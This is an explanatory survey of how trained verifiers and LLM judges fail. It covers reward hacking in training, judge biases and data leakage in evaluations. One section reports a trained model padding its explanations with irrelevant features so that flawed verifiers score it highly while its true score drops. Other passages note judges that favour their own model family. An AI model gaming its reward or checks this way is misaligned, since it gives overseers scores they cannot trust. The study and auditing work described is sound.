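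That is encouraging, but it comes from one family of classifiers. xVerify was also trained on about twice as many examples as the judge that failed, and on more varied ones, so its robustness may come from its training rather than its short verdicts. And Qwen2.5-72B, a general model that reasons before giving its verdict, accepted at most 1.3% of any of the six kinds of trick answer. It is safest to measure a judge's resistance to trick answers separately from its accuracy, and to keep comparing its verdicts with an independent scorer's throughout training.

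### An experiment with a known true reward

That study treated GPT-4o as the ground truth throughout. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a task where a program can calculate the ground truth.

The task is to explain the decisions of an access policy, a list of rules that allows or blocks requests. Each request has ten features, such as the tool it uses and the user's role, with 124,416 possible combinations. A program can run the policy on all of them, so it can find every smallest set of features that is enough to determine a decision. For example, if a policy blocks a request only when the file is confidential and the destination is outside the company, those two features are the only true reasons for a block.

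The exact reward for a model's explanation is the F1 score of the features it cites, 2PR/(P + R), minus small penalties for length and for stating the wrong decision. Precision (P) is the share of cited features that matter, and recall (R) is how much of a complete reason the explanation covers. If two of ten features matter, citing only those two gives an F1 score of 1. Citing all ten gives a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 1, so the F1 score is 0.33.

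The team then spoiled this reward in seven ways:

- The outcome-only verifier checked the decision and ignored the reasons.
- The sufficiency verifier asked whether the cited features were enough to fix the decision, so citing all ten got full marks.
- The recall-only verifier dropped the precision term.
- The noisy verifier misread each feature as cited or not cited with a fixed probability.
- The coarse verifier could not tell similar features apart.
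- The outdated verifier used a policy with one rule missing.
- The language-model judge, a version of Claude Haiku, read each explanation and listed the features it cited, in place of the program that normally did this.

Before training, the team measured each verifier's selection error by counting how often, in pairs of explanations with different true scores, it scored the worse one higher. A tie counted as half. They then trained a four-billion-parameter model against each verifier for 150 steps, while the exact program scored every explanation in the background. The final scores come from 96 explanations of policies that the model had not trained on. The model's score before training was 0.731. Where a table cell has two figures, they come from two runs.

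| Verifier used as the reward | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Language-model judge | 0.090 | 0.865 |
| Outdated (selection error with the most influential rule missing) | 0.042 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Coarse | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Noisy, 15% of features misread | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Outcome-only | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Recall-only | 0.132 | 0.692 |
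| Sufficiency | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |

The model exploited the sufficiency and recall-only verifiers by padding its explanations with irrelevant features. In the first sufficiency run, the verifier's own score on the 96 explanations reached 0.940 while the true score dropped to 0.667. Both verifiers were fixed calculations with no trained parameters, but the model could still exploit them because they scored padded explanations too highly and padding was easy.

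The outcome-only verifier failed because the model nearly always stated the right decision. All its explanations therefore got the same reward, and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps. The outdated and coarse verifiers gave wrong scores, but they mostly ranked explanations correctly and did little harm.

The judge did as well as the exact reward, but this was a single run and the task was easy. The judge only had to identify which features an explanation mentioned, and a program calculated the reward from them. The result supports using a judge to read text for a fixed calculation, but it is only weak evidence about whether a judge can rate the quality of an explanation.

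Verifiers that scored too high did 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored too low, per unit of selection error that reached the training. Ten further sufficiency runs, with different software and models, all lost accuracy relative to the exact reward. Their losses ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, whereas the first run lost about 0.20 against the average of the two exact runs. The direction of the effect is therefore much more certain than its size.

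The audit takes little work and needs no training. For the marble quiz, the designer could write pairs that each contain a sound solution and a bad one, such as "marbles are round, so 3/4", and count how often the scorer prefers the bad one. This rate also matters for best-of-N.

### Work for which no rule exists

For most open-ended work, no program can compute the ground truth, so the labels are people's opinions. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer.

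Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers worked on each group of three proposals, first alone and then in pairs, discussing disagreements and revising their scores. Before discussion, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched an independent researcher's only 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. Among researchers who were strongly confident after discussion, the figure was 68%. The final benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals that one such researcher scored at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experts agree with the label on these pairs 77% of the time.

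The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with it 60% of the time at the highest reasoning effort and 48% at the lowest. With 92 pairs, a model that guesses will often score five points above or below 50%, so 60% is only narrowly better than chance. The other models' results were indistinguishable from guessing.

Some of the models' errors had identifiable causes. Reversing the order of two proposals shifted a model's stated preference by as much as 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, although they were instructed not to. Removing that question improved their accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

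The low scores are limited evidence, because each label is one researcher's preference and nobody yet knows which proposals would have led to good research. A reader of the forum version of *TASTE* objected that neither the raters nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The 77% figure for people also comes from pairs chosen because the choice seemed clear, and the researchers hardly agreed with each other on ordinary pairs.

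None of this helps someone who wants to use a judge today, because the designer can't show that the judge works if the labels are poor, and the models mostly fail if the labels are good. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a larger test of a narrower skill, judging whether the methods in 1,099 real research proposals are sound. They derived most of their labels from reviewers' opinions and obtained separate expert judgements for 327 proposals. Questions about method may be easier to label than questions about which research matters.

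### Combining rules with a judge

When rules miss some right answers, the designer can run them first and send only the answers they reject to a judge, as Huang and colleagues did. This saves computing, though the judge still added 25.7% to the training time in their main run. It also prevents the judge from wrongly rejecting answers that the rules accept. On MATH, the off-the-shelf 1.5B judge working alone accepted only 78% of the right answers, fewer than the rules did, because small models can overthink simple comparisons. Running the rules first raised this to 97.6%.

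An answer passes this system if either scorer accepts it, so every wrong answer the judge accepts lowers the system's precision, and a weak judge may not be worth adding. On Skywork-OR1, adding the same judge raised recall from 0.877 to 0.903 but cut precision from 0.988 to 0.954. Adding the three-billion-parameter xVerify instead raised recall to 0.958 and left precision unchanged.

Li and colleagues instead recommend having a general model filter the answers first and a specialised verifier check those it accepts, so that an answer needs both approvals. This suits tasks where accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a correct one, but the combined recall can't be higher than the recall of either judge alone.

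*The Frontier Must Grow* (Schröder, 2026) describes a training system that admits a judge only if its measured precision is at least 0.9, and never lets it grade output from its own model. The second condition guards against favouritism. Chen and colleagues note that several researchers have found that judges give higher ratings to models from their own family. The system also ranks verdicts by strength, with a judge's at the bottom and those from running code near the top. It uses only the strongest kind of verdict available, and makes no decision if verdicts of that kind conflict.

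In this system, the judge decides only when the stronger checks give no verdict, so it can't overturn a failed test. In Huang and colleagues' system, the judge's only purpose is to overturn mistaken rejections. The right choice depends on what a rejection means. A failed unit test is usually evidence that code is wrong, while a text comparison may find no match for a correct answer. It helps if the fixed check returns "wrong" and "can't tell" as separate results, so that only the "can't tell" cases go to the judge.

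Schröder's main experiments used a programming-language interpreter for their verdicts, so they don't test whether 0.9 is a sensible threshold. The designer also needs to specify which answers the threshold applies to. A judge that accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones has a precision of 0.9 when half of the answers are right. If it grades only answers that the rules rejected, and one in six of those is right, its precision drops to about 0.64. The designer should measure precision on the answers that the judge will grade.

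### Choosing a scorer

Whether to use a trained judge depends on the task, which kind of mistake is worse, and whether anything will be optimised against the score. Training is the main form of such optimisation, but picking the highest-scoring of many samples also tends to select outputs that the scorer overrates.

| Task | If rejecting right outputs costs more | If accepting wrong outputs costs more | If the scorer will be optimised against |
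|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in one fixed form, such as whole numbers or multiple choice | Fixed rule that tolerates untidy text | Fixed rule that requires a marked final answer | The strict rule, after fuzzing |
| Short answers with many valid forms, such as formulas, units or chemical names | Rules first, then a judge for what they reject | Rules alone | Rules first, then a judge that has resisted trick answers, with an independent scorer checking samples during training |
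| Code that a program can run | Tests, with people reviewing a sample of the failures | Tests, with a judge that can reject code but not approve it | Tests that include hidden inputs |
| Explanations that a program can partly check | A judge to read the text and a program to score what it finds | The same, with a penalty for irrelevant material | The same, with the penalty, after measuring selection error |
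| Open-ended work with no rule | People decide, with a judge's comments as an aid | People decide | No trained judge as the only reward until it matches experts on new examples |

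## Testing whether a verifier is ranking the candidates itself

A verifier trained on labelled answers learns to estimate how likely a candidate is to be right, and sorting candidates by that estimate ranks them. Some verifiers are trained explicitly to rank. In *Weak Discriminative Verification Enables Strong Test-time Scaling*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues used 11,670 maths problems, with ten answers each, to train a verifier to score every right answer above every wrong one.

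A single answer from a larger model to a problem from the AIME 2024 competition was right 67.0% of the time. When the verifier scored 32 of the model's answers to each problem, the highest-scoring one was right 79.3% of the time. The second figure is a fair measure of the two models working together, but not of the larger model alone, because the verifier's choices added 12.3 points.

A verifier can also distort a result when it doesn't choose between candidates. If it only grades a ranking that the system has already made, a high grade may just mean that the verifier and the system favour the same candidates. The marble judge that favoured fractions between a half and one would give a good grade to any system with the same bias.

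### How verification narrows the gap between two generators

Suppose a tester compares two generators, the models that produce the candidates. Each generator answers every question eight times, and a verifier picks one of the eight answers. When at least one is correct, the verifier picks a correct one 95% of the time.

| | Weaker generator | Stronger generator | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on one try | 50% | 70% | 20 points |
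| At least one right answer in eight tries | 80% | 82% | 2 points |
| Right after the verifier picks | 76% | 78% | 2 points |

The scores in the last row are nearly equal because the verifier adds 26 points to the weaker generator's score and 8 to the stronger one's. Picking one of the eight tries at random would still give 50% and 70%, so the last row alone doesn't show how much the generators differ.

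Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured a similar effect in *Variation in Verification*. GPT-4o accepted or rejected each solution to a problem without seeing a reference answer. Before this step, Gemma2-27B's solutions were correct 10.3 percentage points more often than Gemma2-9B's. Among the accepted solutions, the lead was only 2.5 points, so verification had removed 75.5% of it.

This result comes from 181 maths problems in one difficulty band, where the study's generators were right 70% to 80% of the time on average. Each model answered each problem 64 times, and the score is the share of accepted solutions that were right, so it isn't a best-of-N result. Across all problems in each subject, the gap shrank by more than 30% for most pairs of models.

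In the study, the cause was that the verifier caught more of the weaker model's mistakes. This differs from the cause in the invented example, where the two generators' pools were almost equally likely to contain a right answer. Zhou and colleagues found that weak models often contradict themselves, while a strong model's wrong solution tends to be consistent throughout. As the verifier, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong maths solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B.

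Error rates as unequal as these could reverse a comparison. Suppose the verifier rejects 68% of the weaker invented generator's wrong answers and 17% of the stronger one's, and accepts 95% of the right answers from both. Out of 100 answers from the weaker generator, it accepts 47.5 of the 50 right ones and 16 of the 50 wrong ones, so 75% of the accepted answers are right. Out of 100 from the stronger generator, it accepts 66.5 of the 70 right ones and 24.9 of the 30 wrong ones, so only 73% of the accepted answers are right and the weaker generator appears to be ahead.

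A tester can prevent the confusion by reporting all three rows of the table. The first describes the generator, the second describes the pool, and the third includes the verifier's skill.

### When the judge could be the search engine

Search researchers have argued about the same problem for several years. To score a search engine, they need relevance judgments, which are labels for which documents are relevant to each query. At TREC, an evaluation programme run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, about six contractors spend two to four weeks labelling a typical task, which costs much more than using a language model.

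Soboroff (2024) writes in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* that "retrieval and evaluation are the same problem." A model that can decide whether a document is relevant could do the searching itself. If its labels become the answer key, the model gets a perfect score by definition, and a search engine that finds a relevant document the model missed gets no credit for it. No system can then outscore the model, even a later one that is better. Human labels also limit how well a system can score, but Soboroff accepts that limit because search engines are meant to extend human judgement to more documents than people can read.

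Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, simulated what would happen if every system ranked its results with the same judge that scores them. They took 75 ranked lists that teams had submitted to TREC in 2024 and re-ranked each one using grades from UMBRELA, a tool that asks a language model how relevant a document is. This improved the lists according to the human labels. When the re-ranked lists were scored with the same UMBRELA grades, twelve had an NDCG above 0.95. Scored with the human labels, those twelve were between 0.68 and 0.72.

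UMBRELA also became less accurate at ranking the systems. Kendall's tau compares two orderings pair by pair. It is 1 when they are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

| Systems compared | Tau between UMBRELA and people, original lists | Tau after UMBRELA re-ranks every list |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 5 | – | −0.40 |

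The inflated scores are clearer evidence of circularity than the drop in tau. The negative tau for the top five systems is based on only ten pairs, and people had labelled only 27 of the queries. Re-ranking every list with one tool also makes the systems more alike, as verification did with the generators, and any imperfect judge has trouble ordering nearly equal systems. Among the top 20, agreement was already poor before the re-ranking.

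A system can benefit even if it uses a different judge from the one that scores it. For the 2024 task, one team built a list from the verdicts of another language-model judge, which used different prompts, to exploit automatic scoring. UMBRELA ranked the list fifth, while people ranked it 28th.

Rankers that only resemble the judge may also get inflated scores. In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025) sorted documents by their human labels to make an "oracle" ranking, the best possible order according to people. On one set of queries, the oracle had an NDCG of 0.892 when scored with human labels, and a ranker based on Gemini 1.5 Flash had 0.747. When Gemini 1.5 Pro was the judge, the oracle scored 0.864 and the ranker scored 0.947.

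Some of this reversal could come from mistakes in the human labels, because the oracle copies them. But the judge ordered the oracle and several deliberately damaged versions of it fairly well, with a tau of 0.60 on one set of queries and 0.87 on the other. Tau fell to 0.08 and 0.14 when the language-model rankers were included, so the judge mainly had trouble comparing those rankers with rankings from another source. Balog and colleagues also had Gemini rewrite the documents, which didn't raise the judge's scores, so a preference for machine-written text doesn't seem to be the explanation.

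### The defence of model judges

Defenders reply that a judge can get individual documents wrong and still rank systems correctly. Upadhyay and colleagues, whose conclusion Clarke and Dietz dispute, found a tau of 0.89 between UMBRELA and people over the original TREC lists and concluded that UMBRELA could replace human labels. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) reports that studies of Portuguese-language search have found the same pattern.

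*NormasTCU* (2026), which introduces a Brazilian search dataset, finds that model judges are usable for comparing systems by NDCG or by the rank of the first relevant result. They are inadequate when the measure is the share of the top ten results that are relevant, or the share of all relevant documents that reach the top ten.

*Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) suggests that a judge might avoid circularity if it is too expensive to run as a search engine, or if it has information that the search engine lacks. Expense gives little protection, because a search engine can use even an expensive model to re-rank a handful of documents. The second defence is better, and Soboroff accepts a version of it. A model trained on human labels for the test queries has information that the systems lack, so it can measure them.

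Labels improve a judge that only measures the finished result. The case for label-free verifiers applies when the judge also helps choose the answer, because labels then become a problem.

In *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026) accept that judging and ranking are the same task and conclude that researchers should reuse rankers as judges. They had eight existing re-rankers label documents as relevant or irrelevant. The re-rankers matched or beat UMBRELA in about 40% to 50% of the comparisons, but each tended to score itself and its own family highest. As a judge, RankLLaMA-7B ranked itself first and RankLLaMA-13B second, while RankLLaMA-13B reversed that order.

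Much of the disagreement comes from comparing different situations. The high correlations were measured on systems that mostly didn't use the judge, so they don't show what will happen once systems adopt it or a similar one.

### Separate judges for training and evaluation

One precaution is to train a ranker on one judge's scores and evaluate it with another's. Nahhas, Cai and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* with about 33,000 children's stories. A language model wrote each story for a given age, moral and culture. The ranker ordered stories with the same specification by how well they reflected the culture.

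Judge B, a Llama 3.1 model, scored the stories from 1 to 5 for training. Judge A, a Yi 1.5 model, scored them only for the final evaluation, not for training or choosing settings. The table gives the NDCG for the top five stories, computed from Judge A's scores.

| How the stories were ranked | NDCG according to Judge A |
|---|---|
| Random order | 0.571 |
| Keyword matching | 0.615 |
| Large ranker trained on Judge B's scores | 0.577 |
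| Judge B's scores directly | 0.689 |
| Faster ranker trained to imitate the large one | 0.771 |

Judge B's own scores did much better than a random order, so the two judges agree to some extent on what makes a good story. The large ranker learned from those scores but gained almost nothing under Judge A's evaluation. Nahhas and colleagues suggest that it learned Judge B's quirks, a kind of failure that a separate judge can expose. However, they report only Judge A's evaluation, so the experiment doesn't show how much better the ranker would have done under Judge B's.

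The best result is hard to interpret. It is surprising that the ranker behind it learned so much by imitating one that barely beat a random order. The best ranker's lead over random is 0.200 in the paper's main results but 0.384 in the significance test. The paper also describes this ranker as trained on the stories in one place and as used off the shelf in another.

Nahhas and colleagues acknowledge that two judges from different developers may still have learned from much of the same text. They also compared the judges' scores on two other datasets and found a correlation of 0.653 on Moral Stories, which was written by people, and 0.046 on a second story dataset. They take the first figure as a sign that the judges follow human norms, but it only shows that the judges agree with each other. The second figure points to a problem with the method, because when two judges' scores are almost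 uncorrelated, a ranker that learns perfectly from one will look useless when scored by the other.

### Four tests

The tests need some candidates whose correctness the tester already knows. They are most informative in the following order.

The first test is to run the verifier alone on the candidates, in random order and without the ranker's scores, and sort them by the verifier's score. The NDCG of this ordering can then be compared with the full system's and with that of a random order, which is 0.64 for the marble pool. If the full system scores 0.85 and the verifier alone scores 0.83, the verifier could account for nearly all of the system's success. If the verifier alone scores 0.65, the full system's ordering must come from somewhere else. A high score for the verifier alone isn't a fault in itself, and the next two tests help find where its preference comes from.

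One test is to score the candidates again with the evidence hidden. For the marble quiz, this means deleting the working and leaving only the answers. If the verifier scores the right candidate higher in 85% of pairs with the evidence and in 80% without it, then 30 of its 35 points above chance don't depend on the evidence, since guessing would give 50%.

The verifier isn't necessarily biased if this happens, because a capable model can solve the marble problem itself and recognise 3/4 as the answer. Zhou and colleagues saw signs of this in their case studies, where verifiers tended to work out their own solutions for comparison. Such a verifier may be accurate, but it is solving the problem again instead of checking the candidate's working. The test is also worth repeating with irrelevant text of similar length in place of the evidence, since a judge may react oddly to a blank.

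The next test swaps the evidence between a right candidate and a wrong one. If the evidence consists of passages that don't name the candidate, the verifier's preference should move with the passages. Swapping worked solutions instead makes each candidate's working contradict its answer. After candidates C and D exchange their working, C reads "There is one blue to three reds, so 3/4" and D reads "Three of the four marbles are red, so 1/3". Neither argument now supports its answer, so both scores should fall. If C keeps its high score, the judge is grading the answer and ignoring the working.

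The next table gives the results to expect from three kinds of verifier when the evidence is a set of unnamed passages.

| What the verifier responds to | Evidence hidden | Evidence swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the passages support the candidate | Preference disappears | Preference moves with the passages |
| What it already believes about the candidate | Preference remains | Preference stays with the candidate |
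| How long or confident the passages are | Preference disappears | Preference moves with the passages |

The first and third verifiers give identical results, so hiding and swapping can't detect a verifier that scores passages higher just for being long. The tester can tell the two apart by writing pairs in which the sound and unsound evidence have the same length and tone.

A final test is to rescore the results with a judge from another source. If a gain disappears, it may have been specific to the first judge, and if it remains, the evidence for it is stronger, though how much stronger depends on the judges. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five models from three companies judge 4,000 pairs of answers from nine chatbots, where people had already voted on each pair. The tau between a judge's ranking of the chatbots and the human ranking ranged from 0.17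 for GPT-6 Luna to 0.89 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

The human votes gave a statistically clear winner in 23 of the head-to-head comparisons between chatbots. Haiku and Flash-Lite each agreed with people on 22 of these and were wrong about the same one, so requiring both judges to agree gained nothing. Luna reached a clear verdict on 14 and was right on only 7. Requiring Luna and Haiku to agree removed most of Luna's mistakes but left 15 of the 23 comparisons without a conclusion. Of the 8 remaining verdicts, 7 were right.

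Without the human votes, a tester who saw two judges agree couldn't have known which of these cases applied. The study is small, and the votes record what users preferred, which isn't always what was correct. Three of the five judges favoured chatbots from their own company more than the voters did, so it is better to pick a second judge whose developer has no system in the comparison.

To test a suspect judge, the tester needs outside information, such as human labels or a program that can compute the right answer. Collecting more of the judge's verdicts isn't enough. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) proves that a judge's comparisons alone can't separate a bias, such as a preference for long answers, from real differences in quality. On 48 sets of real verdicts, every assumed size of bias fitted the data equally well, even with 26 times as many comparisons.

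### Whether fixed rules rank candidates too

One fair objection is that a fixed-rule verifier also encodes preferences. Suppose a program scores candidates on how well the evidence supports them and how much of the question they cover. Candidate X gets 0.9 for support and 0.5 for coverage, and candidate Y gets 0.6 and 0.9. If support is weighted 0.7 and coverage 0.3, X wins 0.78 to 0.69. If the weights are 0.4 and 0.6, Y wins 0.78 to 0.66. In best-of-N, the candidate with the highest score becomes the answer, so whoever set the weights has chosen between X and Y.

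Montgomery and colleagues grouped the 32 answers by final result, averaged the verifier's scores in each group, and subtracted a penalty that was larger for results that few of the answers had reached. A fixed weight controls the penalty. At zero, the group with the highest average score wins, and at a very large value the method becomes a majority vote. On AIME 2024, the majority vote was right 83.4% of the time, and the penalised score, with a weight of 1, was right 86.5% of the time. The same verifier model had scored 79.3% alone, so the improvement to 86.5% came from the fixed formula around it.

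The gap between generators can also shrink when the verifier uses fixed rules. If the candidates were programs and a set of unit tests picked a working one in 95% of the pools that contained one, the two hypothetical generators would still score 2 points apart. Evaluations that use fixed rules therefore still need to report how often each generator is right on one try.

A fixed rule also favours some candidates over others, but anyone can read its weights, disagree with them and recalculate the scores. More importantly, nobody has fitted the weights to labels. A rule that only measures support and coverage has no record of past right answers, so it can't score a candidate higher for resembling them.

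That protection depends on how the designer chose the rule. Montgomery and colleagues chose a weight of 1 because it worked well in practice. A designer who tunes a weight like this on labelled questions no longer has a label-free scorer, although one weight can store far less information about the answers than a language model can.

People can read a rule without understanding its effects. In 2001, Soboroff and two colleagues tried scoring search engines without any human labels. They picked documents at random from those the competing systems had returned and treated them as the relevant ones. The procedure was simple and involved no training, yet it made the best systems look like the worst.

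Aslam and Savell explained in 2003 that the random labels had rewarded systems for returning the same documents as other systems. The best systems ranked too low because they found relevant documents that the others had missed. Nobody had written a preference for popular documents into the procedure, and reading its rules hadn't revealed one, but comparing its ranking with the human ranking did. This is a good reason to run a fixed-rule verifier alone on labelled candidates before trusting it.

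## Removing identifiers and other clues to the right answer

A verifier can score well on labelled candidates without judging their content, because something else in the data gives the answer away. *Leakage in data mining* (2012) defines leakage as introducing information about the target of a prediction that a model shouldn't legitimately have. In the marble quiz, a scorer could find candidate C through any of these clues:

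| Clue | How it could give away the answer |
|---|---|
| Stable name | The right answer was called "C" in most past quizzes |
| Key tied to one candidate | Only C's record has a link to the answer sheet |
| List position | The quiz writer usually puts the right answer third |
| File order | A script saves the right answers before it adds the wrong ones |
| Length | The writer words right answers carefully and keeps wrong ones short |
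| Formatting | Right answers come from a textbook and keep its typesetting |
| Name of the model | The record names a model that is usually right |

RewardBench, a set of paired answers for testing judges, stores the better answer of every pair in slot A. A judge that always chose A would get a perfect score, so Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) randomised the answers' positions before using the dataset in *Reliability without Validity*.

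Items that recur can act as identifiers. *Scoring Without the Engine* (2026), which scores content for AI search engines, first let the same query appear in both its training and test sets. A ranker that was not given the query scored 0.485, apparently because it had memorised which sources did well. When all the records for a query were kept in the same set, that ranker's score fell to 0.065. The gap between two versions of the main ranker also grew from under 0.04 to 0.16, a real difference that the leak had hidden. Hu and colleagues guard against such leaks by keeping each document in a single split.

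### Leaking the label and leaking the decision

All of these clues leak the label, the record of which candidate is right. Data can also leak the decision, the candidate the system chose.

Suppose the system chooses D, which is wrong. As a consistency check, the designer gives a verifier the working for D, without the final answer, and asks which of the four candidates that working supports. If the verifier picks D, the working at least fits the system's choice. But if the record still contains "rank: 1", the verifier can pick D without reading the working. The check then passes every time, even if the working is about something else.

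Label leakage raises accuracy, so a surprisingly high score can be a sign of it. Decision leakage is harder to notice because it only raises the agreement between the verifier and the system, leaving the system's accuracy unchanged. The earlier test, which replaces the evidence with irrelevant text, can also reveal decision leakage. With four candidates, the verifier should pick the system's choice about a quarter of the time, unless a clue remains or the verifier can guess the choice from the question.

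### A perfect score from the order of a search

*LEANPOLISH* (Bourigault, 2026) describes a program that shortens Lean proofs. Wherever a command completes part of a proof, the program tries standard commands from a menu of 15 in a fixed order, stopping at the first one that works and is shorter than the original. It records that command as the winner and the ones it tried earlier as failures.

Bourigault used these records to train a ranker to pick the working command from a group of candidates. It picked correctly in all 718 held-out groups. Choosing at random would have been right 21.8% of the time.

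To find out what the ranker might have learned, Bourigault tried a rule that ignores the mathematics and picks whichever candidate comes latest in the menu. This rule also scored 100%. The program tries commands in menu order and stops at its first success, so the winner is always the last command in its group. Shuffling the candidates within each group wouldn't have removed the clue, because the same command names recur throughout the data and a ranker can learn the menu order from them.

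Bourigault rebuilt the pools by making the program try every command on the menu and record each outcome. The new task was to pick the shortest working command that the program's editing rules allow. In one pool, the first seven commands failed and the eighth, `linarith`, worked. The original search would have stopped there, but the full search found three more that worked. One of them, `omega`, is three characters shorter than `linarith` and became the right answer.

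The new test used 2,388 pools that each contained at least one acceptable command.

| Method | Right on the original groups | Right on the complete pools |
|---|---|---|
| Latest in the menu | 100% | 0.0% |
| Random choice | 21.8% | 8.2% |
| Language model without training on these records | 34.6% | 36.9% (better of two) |
| Trained ranker without the goal | – | 51.0% |
| Trained ranker | 100% | 70.1% |
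| Original search, stopping at its first success | – | 76.9% |

The fall from 100% to 70.1% doesn't measure the size of the leak, because the new task is harder. It has more candidates, and finding a command that works is no longer enough. The comparison within the complete pools is more useful. The ranker did far better than random choice, and hiding the goal (the statement that the command has to prove) lowered its score by 19.1 points, so it used some of the mathematics. Without the goal, it still got about half of the pools right by using the surrounding proof and the commands themselves. The original search also did better than the ranker.

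*LEANPOLISH* also contains a leaked decision. In another task, a model sees a fragment of a proof and has to reproduce the program's edit. The program had deleted the fragment at 558 of the 1,406 test sites, and the prompt at every one of these had a "no local goal" marker, so a rule that deletes whenever the marker appears matched all 558 edits. On one set of competition proofs, this rule saved 90% as much text as a fine-tuned model did. Bourigault therefore also reports results for the replacement sites alone, where the fine-tuned model succeeded 49% to 79% of the time, depending on the source of the proofs.

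### Patient numbers that predicted cancer

Identifiers caused the same trouble long before language models. In KDD Cup 2008, a data-mining competition, contestants ranked suspicious spots on breast X-rays by how likely they were to be cancer. The data covered 1,712 patients, 118 of whom had cancer. Perlich, Melville and colleagues (2008), in *Breast Cancer Identification*, explain that their winning entry used the patients' ID numbers, which fell into three ranges:

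| Patient number | Patients | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20,000 | 254 | 36% |
| 100,000 to 500,000 | 414 | 1% |
| Above 4,000,000 | 1,044 | 1.7% |

In the highest range of patient numbers, all 18 cancer patients and only three healthy patients had numbers below 4,870,000. The more than 1,000 patients with numbers above that were all healthy. The organisers later explained that they had combined data from different periods to get more cancer cases.

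The numbers helped only a little with ranking the spots, raising the team's score from 0.0834 to 0.0882 in its own tests. They helped much more in a second task, where the goal was to produce the longest possible list of healthy patients and any list that included someone with cancer was disqualified. The team's models typically made their first mistake within about 200 patients without the numbers, compared with around 1,100 with them.

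Deleting the patient numbers wouldn't have fixed the data, because the images also differed between groups. Perlich and colleagues trained a simple model to predict a patient's number range from 117 measurements of the image, using only spots that weren't cancer. Its AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing, was 0.865 for the lowest range and 0.75 for patients numbered above 4,870,000. A model could therefore partly infer from the images which group a patient came from and how common cancer was in that group.

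Deletion can even create a clue. Rosset, Perlich and colleagues (2009), in *Medical Data Mining*, describe another 2008 competition, whose contestants had to find hospital records of patients with pneumonia. The organisers removed the pneumonia codes from the records. This left some records with no diagnosis, and every such record in the test data was a pneumonia case. Rosset, Perlich and colleagues estimated that this clue alone gave an AUROC of 0.84, while the runner-up's whole entry scored 0.83. Their own entry scored 0.88 with or without an explicit feature for the clue, so a modeller could have exploited the leak without knowing it. A designer who removes a revealing field should remove it from every candidate, including those where it reveals nothing.

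### How judges react to position, letters and names

A clue can also affect a judge that has never seen the dataset, because the judge may have its own biases, such as favouring answers in a certain position. Norman and colleagues showed 21 judges pairs of answers in both orders and measured how far the share of verdicts for the first position differed from one half. This bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Qwen's verdicts were also almost perfectly repeatable, so a judge's consistency can come from repeatedly favouring the same position.

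Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judges compare summaries of news articles. When the judges had to pick a winner, swapping the order of the two summaries reversed 24% to 53% of the verdicts, depending on the judge and prompt layout. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. Letting judges declare a tie and making them assess each criterion before giving a verdict cut the disagreements between orders by 44% to 65%.

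A judge's position bias on one task is a poor predictor of its bias on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a modest bias of 0.041 in Norman and colleagues' audit. But *BayesJudge* (2026), which also used summaries, found 908 pairs on which the order affected Haiku's verdict. Haiku chose the second slot both times on 794 of these and the first slot both times on one. The order in which the grading instructions list the possible scores can also matter. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), reordering them changed the top-ranked candidate in 21% to 38% of cases even for the least biased judge.

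The evidence on length is mixed. In Zarei and colleagues' study, the longer summary won about 74% of the decided comparisons, and 57% once all the summaries had to meet a length limit. Some of the wins in the first case may be deserved, since a longer summary can include more. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdicts. GPT-4o-mini was a judge in both studies, so newer judges can't fully explain the different results, and the task probably matters.

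With lettered options, a preference for a letter can look like a preference for a position. The system in *PageRecall* (2026) chose D, the last option, for 22 of 50 questions, but a single ordering couldn't show whether the letter or the position was responsible. *Benchmarking and Mitigating MCQA Selection Bias of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) separated the two by reversing the letters, and found that LLaVA-v1.5-13B leaned towards A whether A came first or last. *ABCD* (2026) instead gives every option the same label, such as a dash, and warns against "X", which people often use to mark wrong answers.

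Names can change scores even when the content stays the same. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models choose story elements from a fixed list, then score one another's selections. Selections labeled as the judge's own scored 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale than those labeled as another model's, regardless of which model had made them. Real model names can have larger effects. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), Claude's preference score fell from 60% under its own name to 18.48% under Gemini's.

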